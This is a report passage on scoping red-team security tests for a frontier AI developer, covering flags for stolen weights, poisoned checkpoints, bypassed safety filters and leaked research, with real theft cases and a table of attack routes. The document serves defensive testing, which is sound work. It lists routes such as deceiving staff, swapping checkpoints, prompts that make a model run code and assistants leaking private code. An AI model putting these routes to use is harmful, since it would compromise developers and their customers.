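Banerjee and Aarne argue that the market already protects availability well. An outage costs a developer revenue and annoys its customers, so the developer has good reason to prevent one. Integrity, however, gets too little attention from companies and governments. Other reasons to leave outages out are that service usually comes back, engineers get practice from ordinary breakdowns, and the testers' time is short. The testers also couldn't imitate a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with requests until it stops working, because that would deliberately interrupt the service.

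Thiergart and colleagues list availability as a security objective alongside confidentiality and integrity. They expect hostile states to want either to acquire the most advanced AI or to stop rivals from having it, and a state with the second aim wouldn't care that an outage brings it no profit. However, their draft is mainly about models that developers use internally for research, so it supports the halt flag more strongly than it supports protecting a public chatbot.

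The market argument is weakest where customers have much more to lose than the developer. If a hospital pays $1,000 a month for a model that sorts urgent referrals, the developer loses about $33 in fees for each day the model is down, while the hospital might lose far more. Market pressure also works best on failures that happen often enough for customers to compare suppliers. Customers cannot tell which developer would cope if an intruder shut down every data centre and deleted the backups, because such an attack may never have happened before.

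A long outage deserves one of the few flags that testers have time to pursue if many customers depend on the service and can't switch quickly. A short one probably doesn't. With a member of the control team watching, the testers would have to show that they could stop the model at every site and delete what engineers need to restore it. An authority should ask customers how long an outage can last before it does serious harm. If hospitals could manage on paper for two hours but not for two days, the testers would need enough access to keep the service down for two days.

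## Setting flags for algorithmic secrets

An algorithmic secret usually exists in several forms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that a company holds as code, as internal documents and as knowledge in its developers' heads. A thief could copy the code, take the documents or get a developer to describe the recipe, and any one of these might be enough.

A flag in one system can't cover an algorithmic secret. A developer can still put flags in a few systems where such secrets tend to collect, as long as everyone understands that these systems are only a sample of the places where the secrets might be found.

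### Why secrets are hard to flag

Algorithmic secrets are tiny compared with model weights. Some fit in a few sentences, and even a custom training pipeline may take only tens of thousands of lines of code. At about 40 characters per line, 50,000 lines come to 2 megabytes. RAND's strict cap of 400 kilobytes per hour would stretch a theft of weights over centuries, but an attacker could steal this code in five hours. A cap on volume therefore does little to protect these secrets, and the developer has to monitor what leaves and where it goes.

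Secrets can also leak without touching the network, through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which friendly hackers at 46 companies tried to capture sensitive information just by looking, and succeeded in 91% of attempts. The experiment is a decade old, but people still open their laptops at conferences and in cafés, where others can see the screens.

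The testers are also a risk, because they will remember a method they have read even after deleting the stolen file, and their firm may test a rival developer next year. Flags for secrets should therefore use invented content wherever possible.

Some secrets give a company an advantage for years, others for only a few weeks. A threat-led test takes about fifteen months, so a method named in the scope document might appear in a paper before the testers attack. Putting flags where a developer keeps its current secrets is safer than tying them to one secret.

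### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a scale for secrets with five cumulative "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5, which match the same attackers as RAND's levels for weights. The biggest change from one level to the next is in *compartmentalisation*, which means dividing research so that people see only what they need for their work.

| Level | Who may see a secret | Other main additions |
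|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Staff who have signed a confidentiality agreement that covers research methods | Software that detects intrusions; test models kept off the public internet |
| ISL2 | Teams that need it, by informal custom | Encrypted laptops; security training; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | People on a compartment's written access list | Sensitivity labels and codewords; no personal devices or USB drives; monitoring for suspicious behaviour by insiders |
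| ISL4 | As at ISL3, with two people needed to open the most sensitive material | Separate encryption for each compartment; offline networks; limits on travel and remote work |
| ISL5 | Vetted staff, each in only one of the top compartments | Isolated buildings; no remote work; living quarters on site |

The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. Staff start to notice the restrictions at ISL3, while ISL4 and ISL5 would change how the whole company works. The rule against belonging to two top compartments would be especially hard on AI researchers, who often combine ideas from different areas.

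The levels draw on the judgement of twenty experts, who mostly agreed about ISL1 and ISL2 but disagreed more about expensive physical measures such as soundproofing. Experts from intelligence agencies mostly thought these measures essential against hostile states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Only one of the twenty was listed as an expert in AI research, so the study is probably a better guide to which measures would stop thieves than to which ones researchers would tolerate.

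These levels matter for a test because a flag must be somewhere the testers aren't supposed to reach. If every employee can read every research document, a tester who reads one has shown only that outsiders can get into the company network. At ISL2, teams keep sensitive work to themselves by habit, so a private repository or chat channel can hold a flag. From ISL3 upwards, the control team can check a written list to see who should have access. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend red-team exercises for each compartment, which would require at least one flag in each.

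### Three flags

There appear to be no published flags for algorithmic secrets, so the three below are proposals. All three concern confidentiality. The nearest precedent is the "canary trap", which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include at ISL4. It is a piece of deliberate misinformation that helps a company detect a leak.

| Flag | System | Capture condition |
|---|---|---|
| Repository flag | Restricted code repository | The testers report a secret string from a file in the repository |
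| Document flag | Stores of research documents | The testers report an invented detail from a planted description of a training method that doesn't exist |
| Channel flag | Closed research chat channel | The testers report two strings that a member of the control team posted there a week apart |

Capturing the *repository flag* shows that an intruder could have copied the real code stored beside it, but not that they could use the code, which may depend on data, settings and machines that only the developer has.

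When a researcher copies the whole repository to a laptop, the marker file is copied too, so testers might find the string there without touching the repository. The control team should count that as a capture, because a thief could steal the same secrets from the laptop, and should record where the copy was.

An AI coding assistant that can read all the company's code may also show restricted code to employees who couldn't open the repository themselves. In 2025, researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used assistant, that let attackers extract code from private repositories. Testers should be allowed to query the developer's own assistant, and the flag should count as reached if the assistant prints the string.

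For the *document flag*, a researcher on the control team writes a few plausible pages about an invented method. Each copy contains a different detail, such as an odd numerical setting, so the control team can tell whether the testers found the copy on the shared drive or in an old slide deck. Nobody tells the testers the title, so if they report the detail, they have shown that an intruder could find a valuable document among thousands and recognise it.

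Using a planted document as the flag may make theft look easier than it is. Its author will probably explain the method properly, while real research notes are often unfinished and leave out whatever their author took for granted. Capturing the document also doesn't show whether an attacker could learn methods that nobody has written down.

If colleagues believed the planted document, three researchers might, for example, spend two weeks trying to make the method work. Labelling it as an abandoned experiment would discourage them, but a thief might still want it, because knowing what doesn't work saves effort. The control team should also keep the document out of the training data for the company's models and delete every copy after the test.

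The same invented method could also test whether secrets leak through conversations and screens. Two members of the control team could discuss it in an ordinary meeting room, with the key detail on the display, while the testers try to overhear the discussion or see the screen. Both speakers have agreed to this, and no real secret is at risk. The testers shouldn't leave a recording device in the room, though, because it would also pick up the next meeting.

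The *channel flag* has two strings because a single glance at someone's phone could reveal one. Getting both suggests that a spy could follow the researchers' discussions for at least a week. How much the spy would learn depends on what people write in the channel, and the flag doesn't cover spoken conversations.

Testers who get into a real channel will also see real secrets and staff's private remarks. The control team could choose a channel that has the same protection as the most sensitive ones but contains less sensitive material. The testers should search for the strings and read nothing else.

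### People as supporting systems

In most functions, attackers are interested in people because of their logins, but researchers also know the secrets themselves. The scope document should list the roles behind the research function, but not named individuals, since a list of names could easily look like a list of suspects. The last column of the table suggests what testers could reasonably do.

| Role | Why a thief would be interested | What testers could do |
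|---|---|---|
| Researchers | They know the methods and which alternatives failed | Pose as a colleague and ask to join a closed channel |
| Research managers and executives | They hear about many projects | Send a deceptive message to a work account |
| Engineers who put methods into use | They can read a lot of code | Start with an engineer's permissions and see how far they go |
| Administrators of code, chat and document systems | They may be able to open everything | Ask for a password reset under a false name |
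| Contractors and suppliers' staff | They may have access with weaker protection | Nothing without their employer's consent |
| Former employees | They remember what they worked on | Nothing to the person; check whether old logins still work |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that their experts considered human intelligence the most important threat to secrets. It includes bribery, extortion, seduction, getting a spy hired, and *elicitation*, or steering a seemingly innocent conversation towards what the spy wants to know. Testers can't use most of these methods. European banks' contracts with testers already rule out bribery and blackmail, and no responsible employer would allow testers to seduce its staff.

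A sensible rule would let testers deceive people in their working roles but not in their private lives. For example, they could ring a researcher's work phone and pretend to be from IT, but couldn't befriend her over several months, contact her family or enter her home. Laws on impersonation, privacy and recording conversations differ between countries, so the developer's lawyers would need to approve the methods for each office.

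It is probably better to leave fake job offers out of the test, even though a real spy might well pose as a recruiter and a researcher who is thinking of leaving might say too much in an interview. A fake offer deceives someone about their livelihood, and a reply would tell the employer that the researcher may be thinking of leaving, which it has no business knowing.

If elicitation works, the researcher has told an outsider a real secret. The testers could stop one step earlier and count the approach as successful if the researcher adds a stranger to a closed channel or agrees to send an internal document.

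Testers shouldn't choose which employees to deceive based on nationality. Federal and Californian law prevents OpenAI from excluding workers because of their nationality, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. Testing only Chinese employees could raise similar legal problems, and it would leave all other employees untested.

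The test report shouldn't name employees who fell for a trick, and managers shouldn't punish them. An employee who has seen a colleague disciplined may not report the next suspicious call, which could be a real attack.

The control team can simulate a bribed researcher by giving the testers a researcher's permissions as a leg-up. This tests how well compartmentalisation limits what one disloyal person could take, but not whether anyone would accept a bribe.

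### Three known thefts

The most fully documented case is Linwei Ding's. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. There were more than 1,000 files, according to a 2025 indictment. They covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and software that coordinates thousands of chips to train a model. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, Ding downloaded the material to his own computer.

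By then he had founded a company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document that mentioned experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also alleged that, while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his badge at Google to make him appear to be at work.

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood. On 1 September, the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and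 ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years, according to Atkins's *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding would have reached the document flag if he had been able to open the planted document. He might also have reached the repository flag, since he took details of software. Google had given him access to confidential information for his job, so he didn't have to break in. The weakness was that he could copy files to a personal account for almost a year. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says that Google detected the copying and reported it, but that he had already taken the material.

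At least one scenario should therefore start with an ordinary engineer's permissions and use a stricter version of the document flag. The testers would have to get the planted document into an outside account, and the control team would record how long it took anyone to notice.

Ding's lawyer argued at the trial that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Likewise, the flags can show that someone could take a secret, but not that the thief could build anything with it.

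In early 2023, an outside hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed new technologies. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI. According to The Star's report, which relies on two anonymous sources, executives told staff in April 2023 but not the public, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known links to a foreign government, so they didn't consider the intrusion a threat to national security. The company did not tell the police, and no prosecution appears to have followed.

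This hacker would probably have reached the channel flag and missed the repository flag. They would have reached the document flag only if someone had posted a copy in the forum. A developer that tested only its code and model storage could have passed the test and still had this leak.

In an older case, Anthony Levandowski, an engineer working on self-driving cars, stole trade secrets from Google as he left for Uber. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison in August 2020 (Rosenblatt, 2020, *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*), and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. The stricter document flag is again the closest match for this kind of theft.

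Three cases are too few to show which flag matters most. Victims may never discover a theft, and the theft from OpenAI became public only after more than a year.

### Secrets that spread anyway

One can reasonably argue that setting flags for algorithmic secrets isn't worth the trouble. Researchers publish papers, give talks and take what they remember to new employers. Rivals often discover the same method on their own, and some companies give their designs away, as Meta was doing in 2024.

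It isn't clear that the spread of secrets is bad. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which secrets companies should protect. They point out that a technique for better medical reasoning has very different implications from one that makes it easier to build weapons. In 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the New York Times that her company's latest technology would probably not do society much harm in someone else's hands, but the models of that time were much less capable than today's.

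However, theft can spread secrets faster and more completely than legal routes do. A departing researcher remembers mostly her own work, while a hacker who reads the company's research forum for a month gets everyone's work. A company also decides when to publish a method, and may wait until it no longer gives the company an advantage.

RAND estimates that better algorithms have historically halved the computing needed every eight months, which gives a rough idea of the value of algorithmic secrets. At that rate, if a thief were four months behind and stole enough to catch up, it would be like having 1.4 times as much computing. If the thief were a year behind, it would be like having 2.8 times as much. This assumes that the old trend still holds and that the thief can use everything, which is generous.

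Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks using about a tenth of the computing power. They attribute this at least partly to better algorithms. The example is evidence that methods can make up for a shortage of chips, but not that anyone stole the methods. It also understates DeepSeek's resources, because the company's figure of $5.6 million for its final training run left out earlier research, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

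The argument that secrets spread anyway is strong against ISL5, because few companies would house researchers on site to protect a method that rivals will have in six months. It is weaker against testing, because a flag takes a little preparation and some of the testers' time, and it checks restrictions that the developer already pays for. A developer can reasonably set no flags for methods that it shares with all its staff or plans to publish before the test ends.

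If the testers have time for only one of these flags, the stricter document flag is probably the best choice. The control team could post one copy of the planted document in a closed research channel and put another among the files an ordinary engineer can open. The flag would then cover both the route into OpenAI's forum and the one Ding used at Google.

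## Assembling and checking the scope document

Each of the four critical functions now has three possible flags. The scope document collects them so that managers and the authority can see what the testers may target and what they will leave alone.

### An invented developer's document

Northmere is a frontier AI developer invented to illustrate a scope document. It sells access to a model whose weights take up 1.05 terabytes. It rents its training cluster and serving machines from a cloud company (P1 in the document), but runs its key management and filters on its own machines. A second company, P2, hosts Northmere's code, documents and chat. A third, P3, runs the identity service that staff use to log in.

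The columns mostly follow the ECB's list of required contents, which a bank may set out in any format. The flags are the ones proposed above for each function, and no authority has published or approved them. C, I and A stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

| Function | System | Type | Flag | Capture condition | Outside provider | Reason for inclusion or exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
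| Control of the weights | Weight storage and backups | C | Storage | Testers report the secret string from a marker file beside the weights | P1 | A thief needs only one copy |
| Control of the weights | Key management | C | Key | The system releases or uses a dummy key for someone it should refuse | None | It protects every encrypted copy |
| Control of the weights | Network boundary | C | Transfer | A 105 GB dummy file arrives intact on the testers' server | P1 | It is the last chance to stop a theft |
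| Training | Store of filtered data | I | Data | Testers save a harmless marker file beside the data | P1 | A few altered documents could corrupt a model |
| Training | Checkpoint storage and loading software | I | Checkpoint | A decoy run restarts from a checkpoint the testers swapped in | P1 | A swapped model could reach customers |
| Training | Job scheduler and checkpoint storage | A | Halt | Testers cancel a decoy run and delete all its checkpoints and backups | P1 | Northmere could lose months of work |
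| Serving | Release software and serving machines | I | Model | A machine without customers loads a harmless copy that skipped the release process | P1 | One bad release would reach every customer |
| Serving | Filters | I | Safeguard | After a change of settings, a blocked phrase gets through on a dummy account | None | The filters stop dangerous requests |
| Serving | Gateway and logs | C | Traffic | Testers report a secret string from a dummy customer's conversation | P1 | Customers send private information |
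| Research | Restricted code repository | C | Repository | Testers report a secret string from a file | P2 | It holds unpublished training code |
| Research | Document store | C | Document | Testers copy a planted document to an outside account and report its invented detail | P2 | An employee could copy research out |
| Research | Closed chat channel | C | Channel | Testers report two strings posted a week apart | P2 | Researchers discuss unfinished work there |
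| Billing | Invoicing software | – | None | – | None | Excluded: customers keep their service if invoices go out two weeks late |

The test leaves out billing, which is a critical function. A test manager could check the reason for leaving it out by asking what happened the last time invoices went out late. A real document would also list the countries where Northmere uses each system.

### Ranking the systems

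The table has no row for the identity service, although an intruder who controlled it could log in as anyone at Northmere. Nobody left it out on purpose. In a table arranged by function, a system that supports every function tends to appear either in several places or nowhere.

In De Nederlandsche Bank's blank form, for example, "System 2" fills four of the eighteen rows for the first three functions. A reader who takes the functions one at a time could easily miss this repetition, but listing the functions that each system supports makes it obvious.

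Here is the same exercise for some of Northmere's systems. The software build pipeline, also missing from the scope table, turns engineers' code into the programs the company runs.

| System | Weights | Training | Serving | Research | Functions supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Software build pipeline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Key management | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
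| Checkpoint storage | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Job scheduler | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Filters | No | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| Research chat | No | No | No | Yes | 1 |

A system counts towards a function only if an intruder who controlled it could steal, corrupt or stop something important to that function. Without this rule, the company calendar would tie for first place simply because it is so widely used. The build pipeline and key management both score three, but the pipeline ranks first because it also builds the key management software. An intruder in the pipeline could therefore reach the keys, while one who held the keys couldn't necessarily reach the pipeline.

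This ranking is a rule of thumb, and the financial forms don't include one. The impact assessment that the Bank of England asks for might reasonably take precedence over the count. Counting functions shows how far the damage could spread but doesn't measure how bad it would be in any one place. A spy who wants customers' conversations needs only the gateway and its logs, which support a single function. Northmere should use the ranking to decide which systems to examine first, and shouldn't drop a system just because it supports only one function.

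There are two sensible ways to put the identity service and the pipeline into the document. One is to list them in an annex, as in the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Scope Specification* (2024), the form for a similar British testing scheme. Its annex covers other important systems behind a service, which the testers may still attack if that helps them reach their final objective. Listing the two systems there costs Northmere nothing, but the testers might find another route and never touch either.

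The other is to make the shared systems targets with their own flags, as Norges Bank does with Active Directory. For Northmere, such a flag might require testers to show that they could give any account any permission. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Template* (2020), which the ECB has since replaced, explicitly let banks put shared IT platforms in scope, along with backup and recovery systems.

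Northmere uses the annex and picks scenarios that should pass through both systems. P3 would still have to agree before the testers attacked its machines rather than logging in with a stolen password. If none of the likely attackers would try to reach the identity service, Northmere should give it a flag, even if that means dropping another flag.

### Choosing three scenarios

Suppose the intelligence provider has proposed several scenarios and Northmere's control team picks these three.

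| Scenario | Attacker | Route | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A foreign intelligence service | Tricks a researcher into revealing a password, then takes over the identity service | Document, key, storage, transfer |
| B | A criminal gang that wants a ransom | Buys a backup administrator's stolen login | Storage, transfer, halt |
| C | An engineer working for a hostile state | Starts with an engineer's permissions and misuses the build pipeline | Document, checkpoint, model |

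Scenario A covers confidentiality, B adds availability and C adds integrity. The gang in scenario B steals a copy of the weights and then deletes the checkpoints, so Northmere has to pay to get its model back.

The scenarios contain 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 attempts at a flag. But the storage, transfer and document flags each appear twice, so the testers pursue only seven of the twelve flags. They don't attempt the other five (42%).

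| Function | Flags attempted | Flags not attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the weights | 3 of 3 | None |
| Training | 2 of 3 | Data |
| Serving | 1 of 3 | Safeguard, traffic |
| Research | 1 of 3 | Repository, channel |

For serving, the testers will only try to replace the model. Nobody will try to read customers' conversations or switch off the filters. Northmere could truthfully tell its board that the test covers all four functions in scope, but a director who heard this would probably assume that it included those attempts.

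Even an honest count of flag codes can overstate how many flags a test covers. Norges Bank suggests giving each flag a code that includes the letter of its scenario, such as FL-A-01. The storage flag would then have two codes, one for scenario A and one for scenario B. A manager who counted ten codes might conclude that the test had left out only two of the twelve flags, when it had left out more.

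The 42% figure isn't very reliable either. It counts all the flags equally, and it depends on how finely Northmere divides them. If the company set a separate storage flag for each place where it keeps weights, the percentage would change even if the testers did the same work. A list of the five missing flags is more useful to the board.

If Northmere removed the overlaps, ten attempts would cover ten different flags and leave out only two. But an overlap can be worthwhile if the testers take different routes. They could go after the checkpoint storage in scenario A and the backups in scenario B, which would show whether Northmere protects its second copy as well as its first. A second attempt on the same server by the same route would add almost nothing.

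The document flag is in two scenarios for a similar reason. In scenario A an outsider has to find the document, while in scenario C an employee who may already be allowed to read it has to get it out of the company. Northmere could replace it in scenario C with the safeguard flag, which would leave out four flags instead of five. But Northmere would then no longer test the kind of theft Linwei Ding carried out at Google, so the overlap is probably worth keeping.

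Scenarios can also share their early steps. The Bank of England lets testers carry out common steps once and then pursue different objectives, provided their plan shows which scenario and system each step belongs to. If A and B both needed control of the identity service, the testers could take it over once and use the time saved to attempt another flag.

The testers may still reach some of the five missing flags. The Bank of England expects that testers who get inside a network may come across other flags, and the spies in scenario A might find the research chat while looking for the document. Northmere should record any such discovery, but it can't plan on one. At the end, the testers will also say what else they think they could have achieved with more time. Their opinion is weaker evidence than an attempt would have been, but asking for it takes little effort.

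### Testing the weights alone

Northmere could instead limit its test to the three flags for model weights and keep the same twelve weeks. The testers would then have an average of four weeks for each flag instead of twelve days. The real difference would be smaller, because testers spend much of their time gaining access and the European Commission lets them run scenarios side by side.

The extra time would still be useful. The testers could look for the marker in the research servers, the serving machines and P1's storage, as well as in the checkpoint store and the backups. If one employee refused to approve their request for access, they could wait two weeks and ask another. They could also attempt a transfer too slow to fit into the broader test.

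A test that targets only weights would still be a threat-led test and not an ordinary penetration test, because it doesn't limit the routes testers can take to reach them.

A narrow test is also easier to keep secret. The Bank of England says firms usually need one expert in the control group for each system under test. Northmere's full scope lists about a dozen systems, so a dozen specialists might have to know about the test, compared with perhaps three if it covered only the weights.

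However, all three weight flags concern confidentiality, so under the EU's rules Northmere would have to bring back something like the checkpoint and halt flags. It would also learn very little about serving or research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that someone with access to a model's weights can work out some of the methods behind it, so protecting the weights better also protects a few algorithmic secrets, but most research never ends up in a weight file.

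The Bank of England expects firms to apply a test's lessons to areas that were out of scope. How widely the lessons of a narrow test apply depends on which weakness the testers exploit. If they reached the weights by taking over the identity service, every function at Northmere would have a problem, but a mistake in the settings for one encryption key would reveal little about the security of customers' conversations.

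The broad scope is better for a first test, when nobody knows where the worst weaknesses are, and for a developer whose customers depend heavily on its service. The weights-only scope suits a developer that found in an earlier broad test that its weights were easy to reach, or one that has just installed a new defence such as a cap on outgoing data. It also suits a developer holding a model that would be far more dangerous if stolen than anything it sells.

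Northmere has never had a threat-led test, so it should start with the broad one. The next test could begin with the five flags that the first one missed. Three years between tests is a long time to leave the filters unchecked. An ordinary penetration test could examine them in the meantime, although it would provide less evidence of whether staff would notice a real intruder.

### What a reviewer should look for

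A scope document can have every section filled in and still describe a poor test. The reviewer, who might be a test manager, a board member or one of the developer's internal auditors, can look for four faults, each of which leaves signs in the document.

| Fault | How it shows | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could prove that the testers reached a flag | Phrases such as "demonstrate the ability", with no record or witness | The exact evidence, and a decision on an invented near miss |
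| Weak systems are missing | Reasons for exclusion describe the system's condition instead of the harm an attack would do | The latest list of unresolved security problems |
| Systems that other companies run are missing | The provider column says "none" nearly all the way down | A list of the suppliers that the company pays |
| The scope follows the organisation chart | Functions have the same names as departments, and no system appears twice | The path of one checkpoint from creation to deletion |

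One flag in the ECB's old template requires the "ability to initiate unauthorised credit transfer" in an internet banking service, which would be hard to prove. If the testers steal a customer's password and open the payment page but don't submit a transfer, two people could easily disagree about whether they have shown this ability.

A reviewer can find such problems early by inventing a near miss and asking two people to judge it separately. For Northmere's transfer flag, the near miss could be that the defenders cut the connection after 104 of the 105 gigabytes. Both people should say that the testers didn't achieve the flag, since the file didn't arrive intact.

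The STAR-FS form provides another check, as it includes a question about what the testers must do to prove each compromise. Its examples are exfiltration, insertion and privilege escalation, meaning the testers take something out, put something in or gain a permission they shouldn't have. If a flag requires none of these, its capture condition may be too vague. Northmere's halt flag doesn't fit the examples neatly because the testers delete things, so a mismatch is only a reason to recheck the condition.

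Missing systems are harder to spot because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't in the document. Lists from outside sources can help. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include experimental systems among the places where algorithmic secrets are found, and Northmere has no flag on any of its experimental systems. Its researchers may run half-finished methods on machines that nobody has secured properly, so the reviewer should ask why those machines were left out.

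The scope document might leave out some machines because they are due for replacement in the spring. This kind of reason is common but usually bad, because an attacker could break in before then. A much better reason would be that the machines hold only published methods, if that is true.

Ten of Northmere's twelve flags are in systems that provider P1 or P2 runs, and P1's systems hold five of the seven flags in the chosen scenarios. If testing those systems needed P1's consent and P1 refused, the testers could attempt only the key and document flags. Northmere should therefore ask P1 before finishing the scope document.

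The Bank of England (2025) links the financial sector's growing exposure to attack to its reliance on cloud services, AI and interdependent suppliers. The STAR-FS form requires a firm to name the provider behind each system and explain any decision to keep that provider out of the control group. An AI developer with similar dependencies could adopt the same requirement, because writing down the reason makes a weak one, such as not wanting to bother the provider, easier to notice.

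When a scope follows the organisation chart, it is often because someone asked each department head for a list. Each list may be accurate, but none covers what lies between departments, such as a transfer server that still holds a finished model months after the training team handed it to the serving team. Tracing one checkpoint through the company would probably uncover that server.

The ECB's old template seems to have the same fault in a mild form. It puts mortgages and personal loans under "deposit taking and savings", although it names lending as a separate critical function. It appears to group them by what a high-street branch sells. Northmere's functions are also close to the names of departments, but "control of the weights" spans several departments, and the ranking has already shown which systems the functions share.

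### Deliberate manipulation

Any of these faults could be an honest mistake, but it could also be deliberate, because the people who write the scope may have to answer for the results. The Bank of England tells testers and intelligence providers to report a firm to the regulator if they suspect it of rigging the process to look better. Its first example is "manipulation of the scope to exclude vulnerable or important systems". The others are warning the system owners or the security team, altering the final reports, and pressuring the testers to give a good result.

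The duty to report is useful, but testers aren't well placed to notice a rigged scope. In the EU, they may receive the document only after the authority has approved it, and they can't tell whether someone left out a server by mistake or on purpose. They also depend on the firm for payment and perhaps for future work. They have the best chance of noticing a problem during the attack, if they keep running into an important system that the document doesn't mention.

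Northmere's testers might not have a regulator to report to. Their contract could instead name someone outside the control team to receive such a report, perhaps a board member with no responsibility for security. This is weaker than reporting to an authority that can refuse to recognise the test.

It helps to keep a record of changes in the document. The STAR-FS form has separate lists for the services the firm proposes, those proposed by each regulator that has agreed to give a view, and the final scope. Readers can compare the lists to see what was removed. De Nederlandsche Bank's form has a simpler version log with a date and description for each update. If Northmere's second draft included the experimental systems and its third didn't, the log should record who removed them and why.

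A firm can disclose a system it knows is weak without being embarrassed. If the intelligence provider finds a serious vulnerability before the attack begins, the Bank of England lets the firm fix it immediately. The firm has to tell the regulator, and the testers can then simulate the old weakness so that the fix doesn't put them at a disadvantage. This makes customers safer, and the test still shows what an attacker could have done. The same arrangement would work for an AI developer, as long as it told the testers what it had fixed.

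### Protecting the document

A finished scope document would be very useful to a thief. Northmere's lists the company's most valuable assets, the systems that hold them, the outside companies that run those systems and the shared services that give access to everything else. A leak inside the company would weaken the test, because defenders who read the document would know what to watch.

In its form, updated in June 2026, De Nederlandsche Bank advises institutions to pseudonymise the document as much as possible by replacing real names with codes. Preferably, the document should contain no names or technical details that would reveal whose it is. The bank also asks everyone involved to use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of coloured labels for how widely recipients may share something. The ECB's old template suggested amber, which generally allows sharing with people in the recipient's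 organisation who need to know. Northmere might prefer red, which restricts a document to the individuals who receive it.

A code name would hide a frontier AI developer less well than it hides a bank, because many banks lend money and process payments but only a few companies train the most capable models. The ECB's requirement to name outside technology suppliers makes the developer even harder to hide. The ECB's example names SWIFT, which reveals little because thousands of institutions use it, but naming the cloud company that rents out one particular enormous cluster could identify Northmere immediately.

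Northmere can deal with this by splitting the document in two. The main part uses codes such as P1 throughout, and a separate key explains them. The authority receives both, by different routes, and nobody else gets the key without a reason. Someone who stole only the main part might guess which company it described, but wouldn't learn which servers to attack.

Quite a few people need to see at least the main part of the scope document. The Commission limits knowledge of a test to the control team, the management body, the testers, the intelligence provider and the authority, and requires the control team to consider the risk of giving sensitive information to outside firms. The intelligence provider needs more detail than most. The Bank of England suggests giving the provider a technical overview of each system, and possibly the names of projects and secret assets, to help it search for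 signs of earlier breaches. For an AI developer, these might include the name of an unannounced model.

The testers will read the scope document, so it can't contain the secret strings they have to find, or the title or invented detail of the planted research document. The control team should keep these separately.

Northmere should also keep the document off the systems it describes. If the file were in P2's document store, anyone who took over the identity service could read it, and so could some of the administrators whose work the test is meant to check. The company's AI assistant might also summarise it for a curious employee. Storing it on a few encrypted laptops that don't use the company's normal logins would be safer.

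The scope document becomes more sensitive after the test, because anyone who compares it with the testers' report can see which five flags nobody has tried. Northmere will need both documents to plan its next test, so it can't delete them.

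## What the scope leaves untested

Even if Northmere's testers attempted all twelve flags, including the five that its scenarios leave out, they could use only some of a real attacker's methods. They can't bribe a researcher, spend years working their way into a trusted job, or storm a data centre. The flags also don't cover an attacker who copies a model's abilities without breaking into anything.

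### Sorting the routes

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 "attack vectors", or routes by which someone could steal weights. It included a route if attackers had demonstrably used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that aren't public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes to algorithmic secrets in the same nine categories. Six of these aren't on RAND's list, such as looking over someone's shoulder. Both studies describe their lists as incomplete.

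Neither study addresses which routes a threat-led test could cover. The tables below sort the routes into three groups according to this report's own judgement.

- *Try*: the testers can lawfully attempt the attack themselves in twelve to fourteen weeks.
- *Grant*: the testers can't attempt it, but the control team can give them what a successful attacker would have gained, such as a login, and let them continue from there.
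- *Out of reach*: the testers can't attempt it, and a grant would either hand them the objective itself or teach the developer very little.

These are the routes to model weights:

| Category | Try | Grant | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Flaws that have a patch; known flaws without a full patch | A single unknown flaw | Many unknown flaws at once |
| Abusing logins | Deceiving staff; guessing passwords; finding exposed passwords; widening access already gained | – | – |
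| Undermining access control | Bugs in the access software | Broken encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; stolen secrets behind a security protocol | – |
| Going round the main defences | Wrong settings; less secure copies; weaker ways to log in | – | – |
| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in machine-learning software; prompts that make a model run code | Tampering with machine-learning suppliers | Working out weights from answers; distillation |
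| Unusual access to data or networks | – | Isolated networks; wiretaps | Side channels |
| Physical access | Entering the site; planting devices; beating locks and cameras | Devices in homes and hotels | Breaking open secure hardware; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain | – | Suppliers' services and equipment; outside code; vendors with access to data | – |
| Human intelligence | – | Bribery; extortion; planted job candidates | Pressure on the company; cooperation by its executives |
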